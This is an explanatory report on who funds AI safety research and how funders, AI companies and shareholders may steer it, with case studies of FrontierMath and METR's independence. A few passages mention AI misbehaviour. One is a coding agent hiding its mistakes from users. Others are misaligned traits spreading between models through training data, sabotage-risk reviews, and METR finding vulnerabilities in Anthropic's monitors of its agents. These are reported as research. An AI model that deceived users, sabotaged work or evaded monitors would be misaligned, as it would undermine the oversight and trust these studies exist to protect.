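Journalists have examined Coefficient's role in politics most closely. In 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Coefficient was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Coefficient had "effectively created" the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity.

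The foundation had also given $97 million to a Georgetown University technology centre, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation within two months. People at RAND and at another grantee, the Center for a New American Security, argued that developers of advanced AI should need a government licence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the biggest companies and that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from harms such as bias. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

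Horizon's director replied that it didn't screen fellows for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. However, a foundation document last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed other views. The foundation's spokesman pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional fellows too. Both supporters and critics blamed Congress for having so few technical experts of its own.

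The grants and placements are well documented, but there is little evidence of how they affected legislation. Senate offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows or that senators made their own decisions, though the offices had an obvious reason to say so. There is even less evidence that the network served the AI companies' interests. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but a co-founder of Anthropic publicly opposed the idea. Fellows may well have made extreme risks more prominent in the offices where they worked, which would have influenced the agenda even if no fellow drafted legislation.

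### The replies, and the search for other donors

Coefficient's defenders say that its dominance is partly an accident of history. When it began working on AI safety in 2015, few other philanthropists were interested, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Applicants were also scarce. MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time, was a student side project when Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five fellows.

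This explains how the concentration arose but is a poor reason for it to continue. Coefficient Giving says MATS now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, so the field no longer lacks people who want to join. Experienced leaders may still be hard to find.

A better defence is that a rich foundation can support work that voters and markets ignore. Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost" but also a healthy role for philanthropy, and that infrastructure such as Redwood Research would clearly not exist without it. AI safety seemed weird in 2015, and a committee of cautious donors might have rejected it. But a single donor can also lose interest in weird causes, as Good Ventures did with the areas it dropped in 2024.

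A funder's size also lets it act quickly. In 2026, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages other top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Coefficient says it wants more funders, and it has good reasons to want them. Policy groups on the political right benefit from having right-of-centre donors, and groups working in Brussels benefit from having European ones. Many grantees also limit the share of their budget they take from any single source, which gives small donors unusual leverage. If a group accepts at most a share c of its budget from Coefficient, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another c/(1 − c) dollars from Coefficient. That is one dollar if the limit is 50% and 67 cents if it is 40%. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches as well.

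Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million of the money Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. These donors can choose which of Coefficient's funds to support. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) acknowledges that their choices may shift money between causes in ways Coefficient's staff wouldn't have chosen. Within the AI fund, though, the same grant-makers still choose the projects.

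This makes the field less vulnerable to a sudden withdrawal by Good Ventures, but does little about gatekeeping or shared errors. A new donor would do more to reduce those problems by hiring a different adviser, ideally one who disagrees with Coefficient about something important.

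## How company support can steer outside research

AI companies could fund safety research instead of a dominant philanthropist, but they sell the models that many safety researchers want to study. They can lose customers if a study finds something wrong with those models.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence what scientists learn about their products. Most of its examples come from social media, but little of the account is specific to social networks. Most of the influence it describes requires no fraud. The paper doesn't measure how often each kind of influence occurs.

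### From question to publication

Suppose a university group wants to find out how often a company's coding agent hides its mistakes from users. Before the study starts, the company could affect it by offering to fund research on a different topic, such as hackers who trick the agent. Hackers are a real problem, and the group may decide to study them instead. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the older example of Coca-Cola, which funds research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. That link may be real too, but research on it draws attention away from sugar. A soft-drink company presumably knows this, whereas an AI company's security staff might propose hackers as a topic simply because protecting against them is their job.

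The company also chooses whom to fund. Imagine that 20 researchers test coding agents and each publishes one paper a year. Ten use short tests, which rarely catch an agent hiding anything, and ten use long tests, which often do. The company gives grants to five of the researchers who use short tests, who then each publish three papers a year. Reassuring papers rise from 10 a year to 20 while worrying ones stay at 10, even though no researcher has changed their methods or opinions. This is called industrial selection, and according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues it happened in research on heart drugs. Drug companies supported only scientists whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe and effective, and those scientists often became prominent. A company's staff may cause this unintentionally, just by preferring applicants whose methods resemble their own.

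Next, the group may ask the company for records of real sessions with the agent and get only some of them. In one project, Meta is sharing data about teenage users with four laboratories, which aren't allowed to request the content those teenagers saw. Meta's researchers had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories can't check that finding. Teenagers' privacy is a good reason to withhold such data, but withholding it still leaves a gap in the research.

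Accidents can do similar damage. Researchers in an earlier Meta programme waited almost two years for a dataset, then produced several papers before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no indication that Meta had left these users out on purpose.

The way researchers test for statistical significance can also favour the company. They often report a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none. One Meta study of well-being counted a benefit as significant if p was below 0.1. A later project by Meta and academics on the 2020 US election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with p = 0.015. The researchers then adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised p to 0.076, and treated the effect as not significant.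 The adjustment was sensible, because a study that tests many outcomes will find some effects by luck. But if researchers use a loose rule for benefits and a strict one for possible harms, the product will look better than it is, even if the rules were chosen by separate teams that didn't coordinate.

Contracts give a company more direct control. Meta had to approve every experimental design in the election project, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all their data or pay $42,000 a month. An AI company may reasonably ask to read a draft to remove instructions for a dangerous attack. If the contract also lets the company reject the paper, using that veto to suppress an unwelcome result takes a deliberate decision. However, an unused veto can also suppress results if researchers drop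 those they expect the company to reject.

When a paper it supported comes out, a company can promote it or ignore it. Publicising only favourable studies is ordinary marketing, but regulators who hear mostly about those studies will get a skewed picture, even if everything the company publicises is true.

The doctoral student who ran the tests may also want to work for the company. She might soften a sentence in the summary without anyone asking her to. This is probably the hardest influence to document, because nobody else knows the original wording.

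### Why access is different from cash

In-kind support creates a different dependence from cash. A group that loses a $100,000 grant can look for the money elsewhere, but if it loses access to an unreleased model, it may be unable to replace it at any price, since only one company has it. A company can also switch off access at any point in the project, whereas a funder can't easily take back cash that a group has spent.

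Social media researchers have already faced this problem. In the mid-2010s, most platforms let them collect data in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which connects one program to another. Platforms began restricting this access after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had misused Facebook data. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track what was spreading on its sites, and X ended its affordable options for academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that researchers who rely on an API may hesitate to publish work based on data gathered in other ways, for fear of losing access to the API, even if the company has made no threat.

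A company's leverage depends on how easily researchers could replace what it gives them. Ordinary computing time is the easiest to replace, because many companies rent it out. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so researchers can keep using the model even if they fall out with its developer. Credits for a closed model are riskier because the company can raise its prices, limit the credits to certain models or retire the model, and a study of how that model behaves can't continue on a competitor's. Access to a company's internal systems usually has no substitute.

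Credits don't pay salaries, so a university group that loses them can still pay its staff. A company that gives only credits has less power over the group's survival than a foundation that pays all the wages, but more power over whether the group can study that company's models.

### Four programmes from 2026

In 2026, companies launched or backed several programmes for outside safety researchers. The terms of four of them differ in who decides what.

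| Programme | What recipients get | Who sets topics | Who selects | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, mentoring, credits | OpenAI lists priorities | OpenAI | Fellows must produce something like a paper or dataset; any right of review is unclear |
| Thinking Machines grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | The company suggests topics, and applicants may propose others | Applicants approach the company | Unclear |
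| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $1 million per project | The funders | The funders, jointly | Recipients normally keep their intellectual property, but a funder can propose extra conditions |
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Computing valued at $50 million a year | Nvidia limits it to the safety and security of AI agents | Nvidia names three university partners; unclear for the rest | Unclear |

OpenAI (2026) describes its fellowship as support for independent research. The fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and its priorities include testing models, overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors. A mentor can save a fellow months of mistakes, but also works for the company whose products the fellow may be testing. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they cannot easily study how it trains its models. They also have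 less than five months to produce a substantial result, which may favour projects that a mentor already has in mind.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) models. The company had recently released its own open-weight models, and some of the topics it suggests could produce results it wouldn't like. One topic is whether safeguards can survive when someone retrains a model to remove them. The company says a proof that they can't would also be useful.

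Another suggested topic is "marginal risk", the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. Measuring this is sensible, but it can make companies that release open-weight models look better than they should. If each company compares its new model only with those already available, every release can look almost harmless while the total risk keeps rising. The list of topics is open, so researchers who think this is the wrong measure can propose another.

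The multi-agent call offers cash and has the most detailed terms. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), up to $10 million is available to study how large numbers of AI agents from different organisations behave together. The other backers are Google's charitable arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

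These funders consider applications jointly, so Google DeepMind can't choose all the winners alone. However, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* warns applicants that whichever funder pays for a project may add its own limitations to the final award if both sides agree, so researchers need to read the award as well as the call. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, usually pays for large projects one year at a time and decides on the next year after a progress report. It judges progress against goals the researchers set themselves, which makes it harder for a funder to punish an unwelcome result.

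The funders had more influence over the topics. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* credits three papers with inspiring the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The funders exclude work on the concentration of power and unequal access to powerful agents, which they treat as a separate agenda. They also prefer testing and strengthening existing systems for communication between agents to building replacements. They say replacing entrenched systems is less practical, and they may be right, but this preference also suits Google, which introduced one of the existing systems, A2A.

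Other conditions go against a company's commercial interest. The funders reject work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, and they ask why the market wouldn't solve the problem. If they apply that test strictly, the grants are less likely to replace research that Google would have paid for anyway.

Nvidia will deliver its computing through its British cloud partners. Most is for the wider safety and security research community, and the rest is for Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London (UCL). CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported that the computing would be dedicated to testing the safety of agents. But the UCL laboratory explores new open-source AI designs, and the Oxford one develops systems that learn and adapt alongside people, so some of the work could also make AI more capable. Nvidia benefits if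 everyone uses more computing, regardless of which company's model a study reflects badly on. The pledge, worth $50 million of computing a year, would not cover research on whether governments should restrict chip sales, though that research would need far less computing.

### The FrontierMath case

None of these programmes has run long enough to show how its sponsor handles a dispute. Epoch AI's experience with OpenAI is a more complete example. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had set a record of about 25% on the benchmark. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

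Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

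Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath didn't know that OpenAI was funding it. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, says they had to sign confidentiality agreements and couldn't discuss the problems by email, in case the questions leaked. The post's author believed that most contributors expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private. Commenters added that some contributors would have refused to work for an AI company, and that many people accept lower pay from a non-profit than from OpenAI.

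Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. Epoch later admitted that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why its name stayed secret, but Epoch was responsible for leaving many contributors unaware that any company was involved.

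This failure of disclosure doesn't show that o3's score was wrong, but OpenAI could have inflated the score by training the model on the solutions. Epoch had only a verbal promise that it wouldn't. A subtler method would be to use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions would each solve 20% of 300 problems on average. If their scores vary independently, the best version will typically score about 24% by luck. Publishing only that score would exaggerate the model's ability, even if it had never trained on the problems.

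There is no evidence that OpenAI did either of these things. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. One commenter pointed out that work on the problems had begun only around September, which left little time to use them before December. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until running its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

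That test wasn't ready. Besiroglu had described the held-out set in his apology as if it already existed, but Epoch said in its statement that it was still being finalised. Even when complete, a set of 50 problems can reveal only a large distortion, because a model that truly solves 25% of such problems would score between 20% and 30% only about two thirds of the time. The accusation that OpenAI distorted the score therefore remains unproven, but Epoch has admitted the failure to disclose.

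Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its *Funders* page now lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including two with OpenAI in 2026 for further work on FrontierMath. Epoch also says it considers, when choosing partners, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

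The list gives amounts for nearly all of Epoch's grants but for none of its company contracts, so readers can't calculate how much of its income comes from OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is right, Epoch as a whole probably didn't depend on OpenAI, since Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 alone. But OpenAI could set the terms for FrontierMath because it was paying for it.

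### What company support makes possible

Epoch approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, but without OpenAI the full benchmark might have been smaller or come later. Epoch could also test other companies' models on the benchmark's problems, so OpenAI funded a tool the public could use to compare models.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that company support has benefits, and they don't want to separate companies and universities completely. Collaboration can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and bring their findings into products. If the university group in the earlier example finds that the coding agent hides its mistakes, the company's engineers are the people who can fix it.

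Company programmes can also produce findings that are awkward for the industry. Anthropic gives its outside fellows company mentors and about $15,000 a month for computing. Some of them studied a model that had a preference for owls and used it to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only between models built on the same base. This is a problem for any company that trains models on the output of other models. However, Anthropic chose to publicise this example, so it doesn't show how the company would treat a study that blamed its own staff.

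Companies can give up some control by paying into a shared fund, such as the Alignment Project or the AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund also has philanthropic backers, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A shared fund can pay for salaries and computing, but it can't give anyone access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Company support is therefore hardest to replace for studies that need such access, and the researchers who do them have the least power to refuse a company's terms because they can't take the work elsewhere.

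## Donors and foundations that own shares in AI companies

An AI company's shareholders can influence safety research even if the company doesn't fund it. For example, a donor might own shares in a company and also fund a group that tests the company's models. If the group finds a serious fault, the share price may fall, and the donor may lose far more than the grant was worth. The donor has a conflict of interest even if they never mention the shares to the researchers.

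### Who controls the shares

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion. A higher figure, $167 billion for the end of 2025, also counted rights to more shares, which may explain the difference. The foundation promised at least $1 billion in grants for 2026, for purposes including health, jobs and AI resilience.

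The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so it could do more about a dangerous model than any outside donor. But most of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, to its own board. He should be able to judge safety proposals well. The foundation's other announcements that month were about voice technology, health data and forecasts for small farmers.

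Anthropic plans a different arrangement, a Public Benefit Fund set up as a limited liability company that Anthropic will wholly own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If stockholders agree, the fund will start with 5% of Anthropic's shares. Olson calculates that these would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion.

Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the baseline or explained how it will calculate the steps. If the company's value rises to four times the baseline, the fund's stake could depend heavily on the method. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the company passes three steps and the fund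 could hold 11%. If each step adds half the baseline, the company passes six and the fund could hold 17%.

Anthropic will control the fund unless it adopts rules that prevent this, and it has promised details in the coming months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, chooses some of Anthropic's directors. In 2023 the trust chose one of the five directors and expected to choose three eventually, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. These directors could protect the fund from commercial pressure, although the trust can't dismiss executives.

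Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* counts six founders, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* counts seven. The Transformer article also cites a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of the company. If the estimate is right, the seven pledges cover about 10% of Anthropic. Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

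About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their donations. For early employees, the company added three dollars for every dollar they gave, so a donation of $1 million in shares could produce $4 million for charity. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The fund and the founders account for about 15% of the company, which leaves about 5% for employees and the company's matching contributions.

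Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, hold a smaller stake. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites two Forbes estimates of the shares they moved into a non-profit vehicle, one of $500 million in November 2025 and the other of at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, because it groups private investments into general categories.

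Much less money has reached safety researchers than these holdings might suggest.

| Shareholder | Holding | Who chooses the grants | Known payments for AI safety research by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | The foundation | No separate figure; nearly $200m paid for all purposes by late September |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic, if stockholders agree | Anthropic, unless it adopts other rules | None known |
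| Anthropic's founders and employees | About 15% of Anthropic pledged, including the company's match | Mostly the individuals | No published total |
| Tuna and Moskovitz | Up to 0.8% of Anthropic | The couple, with Coefficient's advice | Large grants, but no figure for money from Anthropic shares |

The OpenAI Foundation may have funded some safety research through its AI resilience programme, but it hadn't listed the programme's recipients by November. Anthropic's fund may never pay for much safety research, since the company does its own in-house and has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible focus for the fund.

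### Why the legal form matters

In the United States, a private foundation must normally spend about 5% of the value of its investments on charitable purposes each year. It must also file a public tax return that lists its grants. A public charity files a public return too, but has no general duty to pay out 5%. An organisation's name doesn't determine which rules apply to it, and the OpenAI non-profit has historically filed as a public charity. If the 5% rule applied to a stake of $130 billion, the non-profit would have to spend about $6.5 billion a year, more than six times the minimum it promised for 2026.

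Charities' public tax returns are useful but appear late. A charity that uses the full filing extension can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027. Until then, outsiders depend mostly on what the charity chooses to announce.

A company-owned LLC normally doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount each year or file its own public return, so Anthropic's fund could hold its shares for ten years without making a grant. Once Anthropic goes public, its accounts may show the fund's total spending, but they probably won't list each recipient. Anthropic could disclose the grants in the public-benefit report it plans to publish.

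The LLC does have advantages. Anthropic says it wants the flexibility to pay groups of people directly as well as support non-profits. It has also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. That promise is self-imposed, whereas charity law bans American foundations from supporting election candidates.

For a safety researcher, the most important difference between a company's fund and an independent foundation is who controls it. A university group might ask Anthropic's fund for $5 million to study whether Claude, the company's model, hides its mistakes from users. Anthropic controls the fund and also sells Claude, and a bad result could reduce the value of the fund's shares. The directors of an independent foundation have a legal duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they ignore it. They might still hesitate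 over the grant if their foundation owned a lot of Anthropic stock.

### What a fall in the share price would do

A research group can estimate how much it depends on one company's share price:

fall in the group's budget = s × a × d

Suppose a funder provides 40% of a research group's budget and keeps half its assets in one AI company. If the company's shares lose half their value, the funder loses a quarter of its assets. If it then cuts its grants by the same proportion, the group loses 10% of its budget. A group that spends $5 million a year would have to find $500,000 elsewhere or cut perhaps two or three jobs.

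The formula applies only if the funder still owns the shares and cuts every grant in proportion to the loss in its total assets, its other investments keep their value, and no other donor changes its grants. If AI shares fall generally, several donors could lose money at once. If a second funder provides 30% of the same group's budget and has 90% of its assets in AI companies whose shares fall by the same percentage, the group loses another 13.5% of its budget. Its total loss is then almost a quarter of its budget, even though it has two funders.

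Funders may cut their giving by much less or much more than the formula predicts. If the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake lost half its value, the rest would still cover grants of $1 billion a year for 65 years, so the foundation wouldn't have to cut anything. But an Anthropic founder might postpone all giving until the price recovered, and a group that had hired people in expectation of a gift would then lose all of it.

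For groups that depend on Good Ventures, the estimated financial risk from a fall in Anthropic's share price varies widely with the estimate of Good Ventures' stake. The figures here assume that the stake is additional to the $10.1 billion in the tax filing and pays for the same kinds of grant. At $500 million, it would make up about 5% of the combined assets, and at $7.7 billion, about 43%. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, a group that got 40% of its budget from Good Ventures would see its total budget fall by about 1% on the low estimate and about 9% on the high one.

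Donors who own shares in AI companies could influence the research agenda even if share prices never fell. Transformer quotes a forum user who expects donors in the AI industry to be reluctant to harm the source of their wealth, and suggests that campaigners such as PauseAI will get little of Anthropic's new wealth. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor and now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping companies reduce risks in ways "that don't slow them down", an approach that a donor can sincerely believe in and still profit from.

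Jaan Tallinn's record is evidence that shareholders don't only fund research that suits their companies. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet he has called for speed limits on AI development and was the donor behind SFF's large recommendation for MIRI in 2025. Most Anthropic employees may not give as independently, because they have less money to spare than Tallinn and work for the company.

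### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let in "embedded evaluators". These outsiders would have access much like an employee's, check a company's safety practices and report incidents. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, was an obvious candidate.

Days later Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, attacked the arrangement in a long post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. According to Protos, he claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which support METR, and that METR gives Anthropic oddly positive safety reviews. He also claimed that the same wealth pays for alarming journalism that pushes up Anthropic's value, and he called for a congressional investigation. Protos did not check his claims. Its article is hostile to Amodei and compares him to Sam Bankman-Fried,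 though it adds that nobody accuses Amodei of stealing customers' money.

METR had recently become much richer. In an August funding update in its *Updates*, it announced about $71 million of new commitments over six months. Its largest earlier award was probably the roughly $17 million described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which came through a donor group based at the conference organisation TED. Impala's charity database entry, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, shows expenses of $8.2 million. At that rate, $71 million would last nearly nine years, but METR intends to grow and will presumably spend it faster. Protos doubled the $71 million and called the result an annual figure, which is misleading because a donor may commit several years' support at once.

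Bass's post suggests that AI companies pay METR, that METR's donors profit from Anthropic's success, and that the people involved are too close to each other. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

### Payment by AI companies

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It describes donations as its main source of income and also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. In its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, METR also says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Protos offers no evidence to the contrary.

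METR also refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct, and METR's *Why donate?* repeats this rule for prospective donors. The rule should cover executives, since they are employees too. It seems to be stricter than METR's earlier policy. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

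METR's stricter rule, which bars donations from Anthropic's employees, will matter more as those employees start to sell their shares. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Other evaluators may not have a similar rule. METR's stated rule doesn't mention former employees, employees' relatives or outside investors.

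METR does accept model access and what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units in which companies charge for using a model. METR's *Featured Research* mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as providers, and METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free tokens for evaluations are easy to justify, since an evaluator can hardly test a model without using it, but free tokens for METR's everyday work are closer to a gift. METR's funding statement gives no value for them.

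METR depends on donors because it doesn't accept cash from AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argued in 2025 that outside assessors had no suitable source of funding and that philanthropy was too unpredictable to support them properly. If METR also refused money from donors with a stake in AI, it would have to find donors who are rich and interested in AI but not invested in it.

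### Donors with Anthropic shares

METR's published list of donors includes individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Astralis Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute, and funds run by Longview Philanthropy. Good Ventures and Coefficient, the funders in Bass's account, are not on the list, but it ends with "many others", so it isn't complete. It also gives no amounts.

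Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach METR through SFF, which he now helps to fund and whose recommendations are included in METR's list. However, SFF's 2025 grant to METR came from Tallinn. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* puts that grant at $120,000, with up to $428,000 more in matching funds. Even the full $548,000 is less than 1% of METR's new commitments.

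Bass seems to have overlooked better examples. Tallinn was an early Anthropic investor, and so was Eric Schmidt, whose foundation is on METR's list. It is unclear whether either still holds his shares. Indirect financial exposure is therefore likely, but nobody outside METR can say how large it is.

The formula suggests that METR would lose little funding if Anthropic's share price fell. Suppose donors with 43% of their assets in Anthropic provided a fifth of METR's budget, and a harsh METR report made Anthropic's shares fall by 10%. METR would lose 0.2 × 0.43 × 0.1, or less than 1% of its budget. But a donor with a $7.7 billion stake would lose $770 million, more than ten times what METR raised in six months.

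So a donor could have a strong motive to discourage a harsh report even though METR would have almost no motive to soften it. To change METR's behaviour, the donor would have to threaten to stop giving, or METR's staff would have to fear that it might. The formula doesn't cover either case because it assumes donors cut grants only in proportion to their losses. Protos reports no such threat. METR's range of donors should make a threat less effective, but without knowing how much each one gives, readers can't tell whether METR could easily do without the largest.

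### Personal and career ties

The ties between people are the best documented of the three. METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. At about that time, the center's founder, Christiano, was a member of the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Ajeya Cotra, the former Coefficient strategist, is on METR's technical staff and also advises Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors.

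In a field with perhaps a few hundred experienced people, many will have worked together, and an evaluator with no such ties might lack the necessary skills. Some ties could make an evaluator harsher, for example if someone left a company over a safety disagreement. But colleagues who have known each other for years may find the same arguments convincing, and someone who hopes to work at Anthropic one day may avoid annoying it. Nobody seems to have measured how much either of these affects METR's reports.

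Critics take these ties seriously partly because evaluators ask the public to trust their independence. In autumn 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. The letter calls on AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The forum's chair comes from the non-profit Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

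Joe Bak-Coleman, who also led the 2025 paper on industry influence in technology research, responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) that many of the Forum's own members fail this standard. He mapped the connections between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and evaluators. For instance, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation in the map, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview. Bak-Coleman asked whether anyone would accept oil company inspectors who had similar backgrounds and donors.

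Bak-Coleman's strongest argument uses METR's own policy, which tells staff to write down the details of a possible conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the shareholdings and job histories could easily have that effect. He expects people to reply that some donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, but he answers that the structure still looks bad and that an evaluator without public trust can't provide meaningful oversight.

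This is a sound argument about trust but weaker evidence of biased results. A map of connections doesn't show how much money passed along each one, or how recently, so it can make a former adviser look as important as a donor who pays half the salaries. Bak-Coleman says he relied heavily on AI to build the graphic and asks readers to report errors. He doesn't compare the conclusions of closely connected evaluators with those of others.

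### Whether METR can act as a check

SE Gyges titled an essay "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" METR's publications provide part of the answer. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week test at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research. A group that wanted to protect Anthropic would have had reason to publish only the OpenAI report.

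METR has also reviewed Anthropic's accounts of the risks from its models. In one of these, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, so METR could see what Anthropic left out of the public version. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised a later review by saying that METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low.

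That pattern fits an honest evaluator that thinks Anthropic reached the right answer for poor reasons, but it also fits one that criticises details and avoids the conclusion that would hurt the company most. The published criticism shows that METR can embarrass Anthropic, which counts against Bass's picture of a purely friendly reviewer. A better test will come if METR concludes that a risk is high just before an important release.

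METR's freedom to publish depends on its agreements with the companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. One person told Reuters that the talks with Anthropic appeared to have changed by 8 October.

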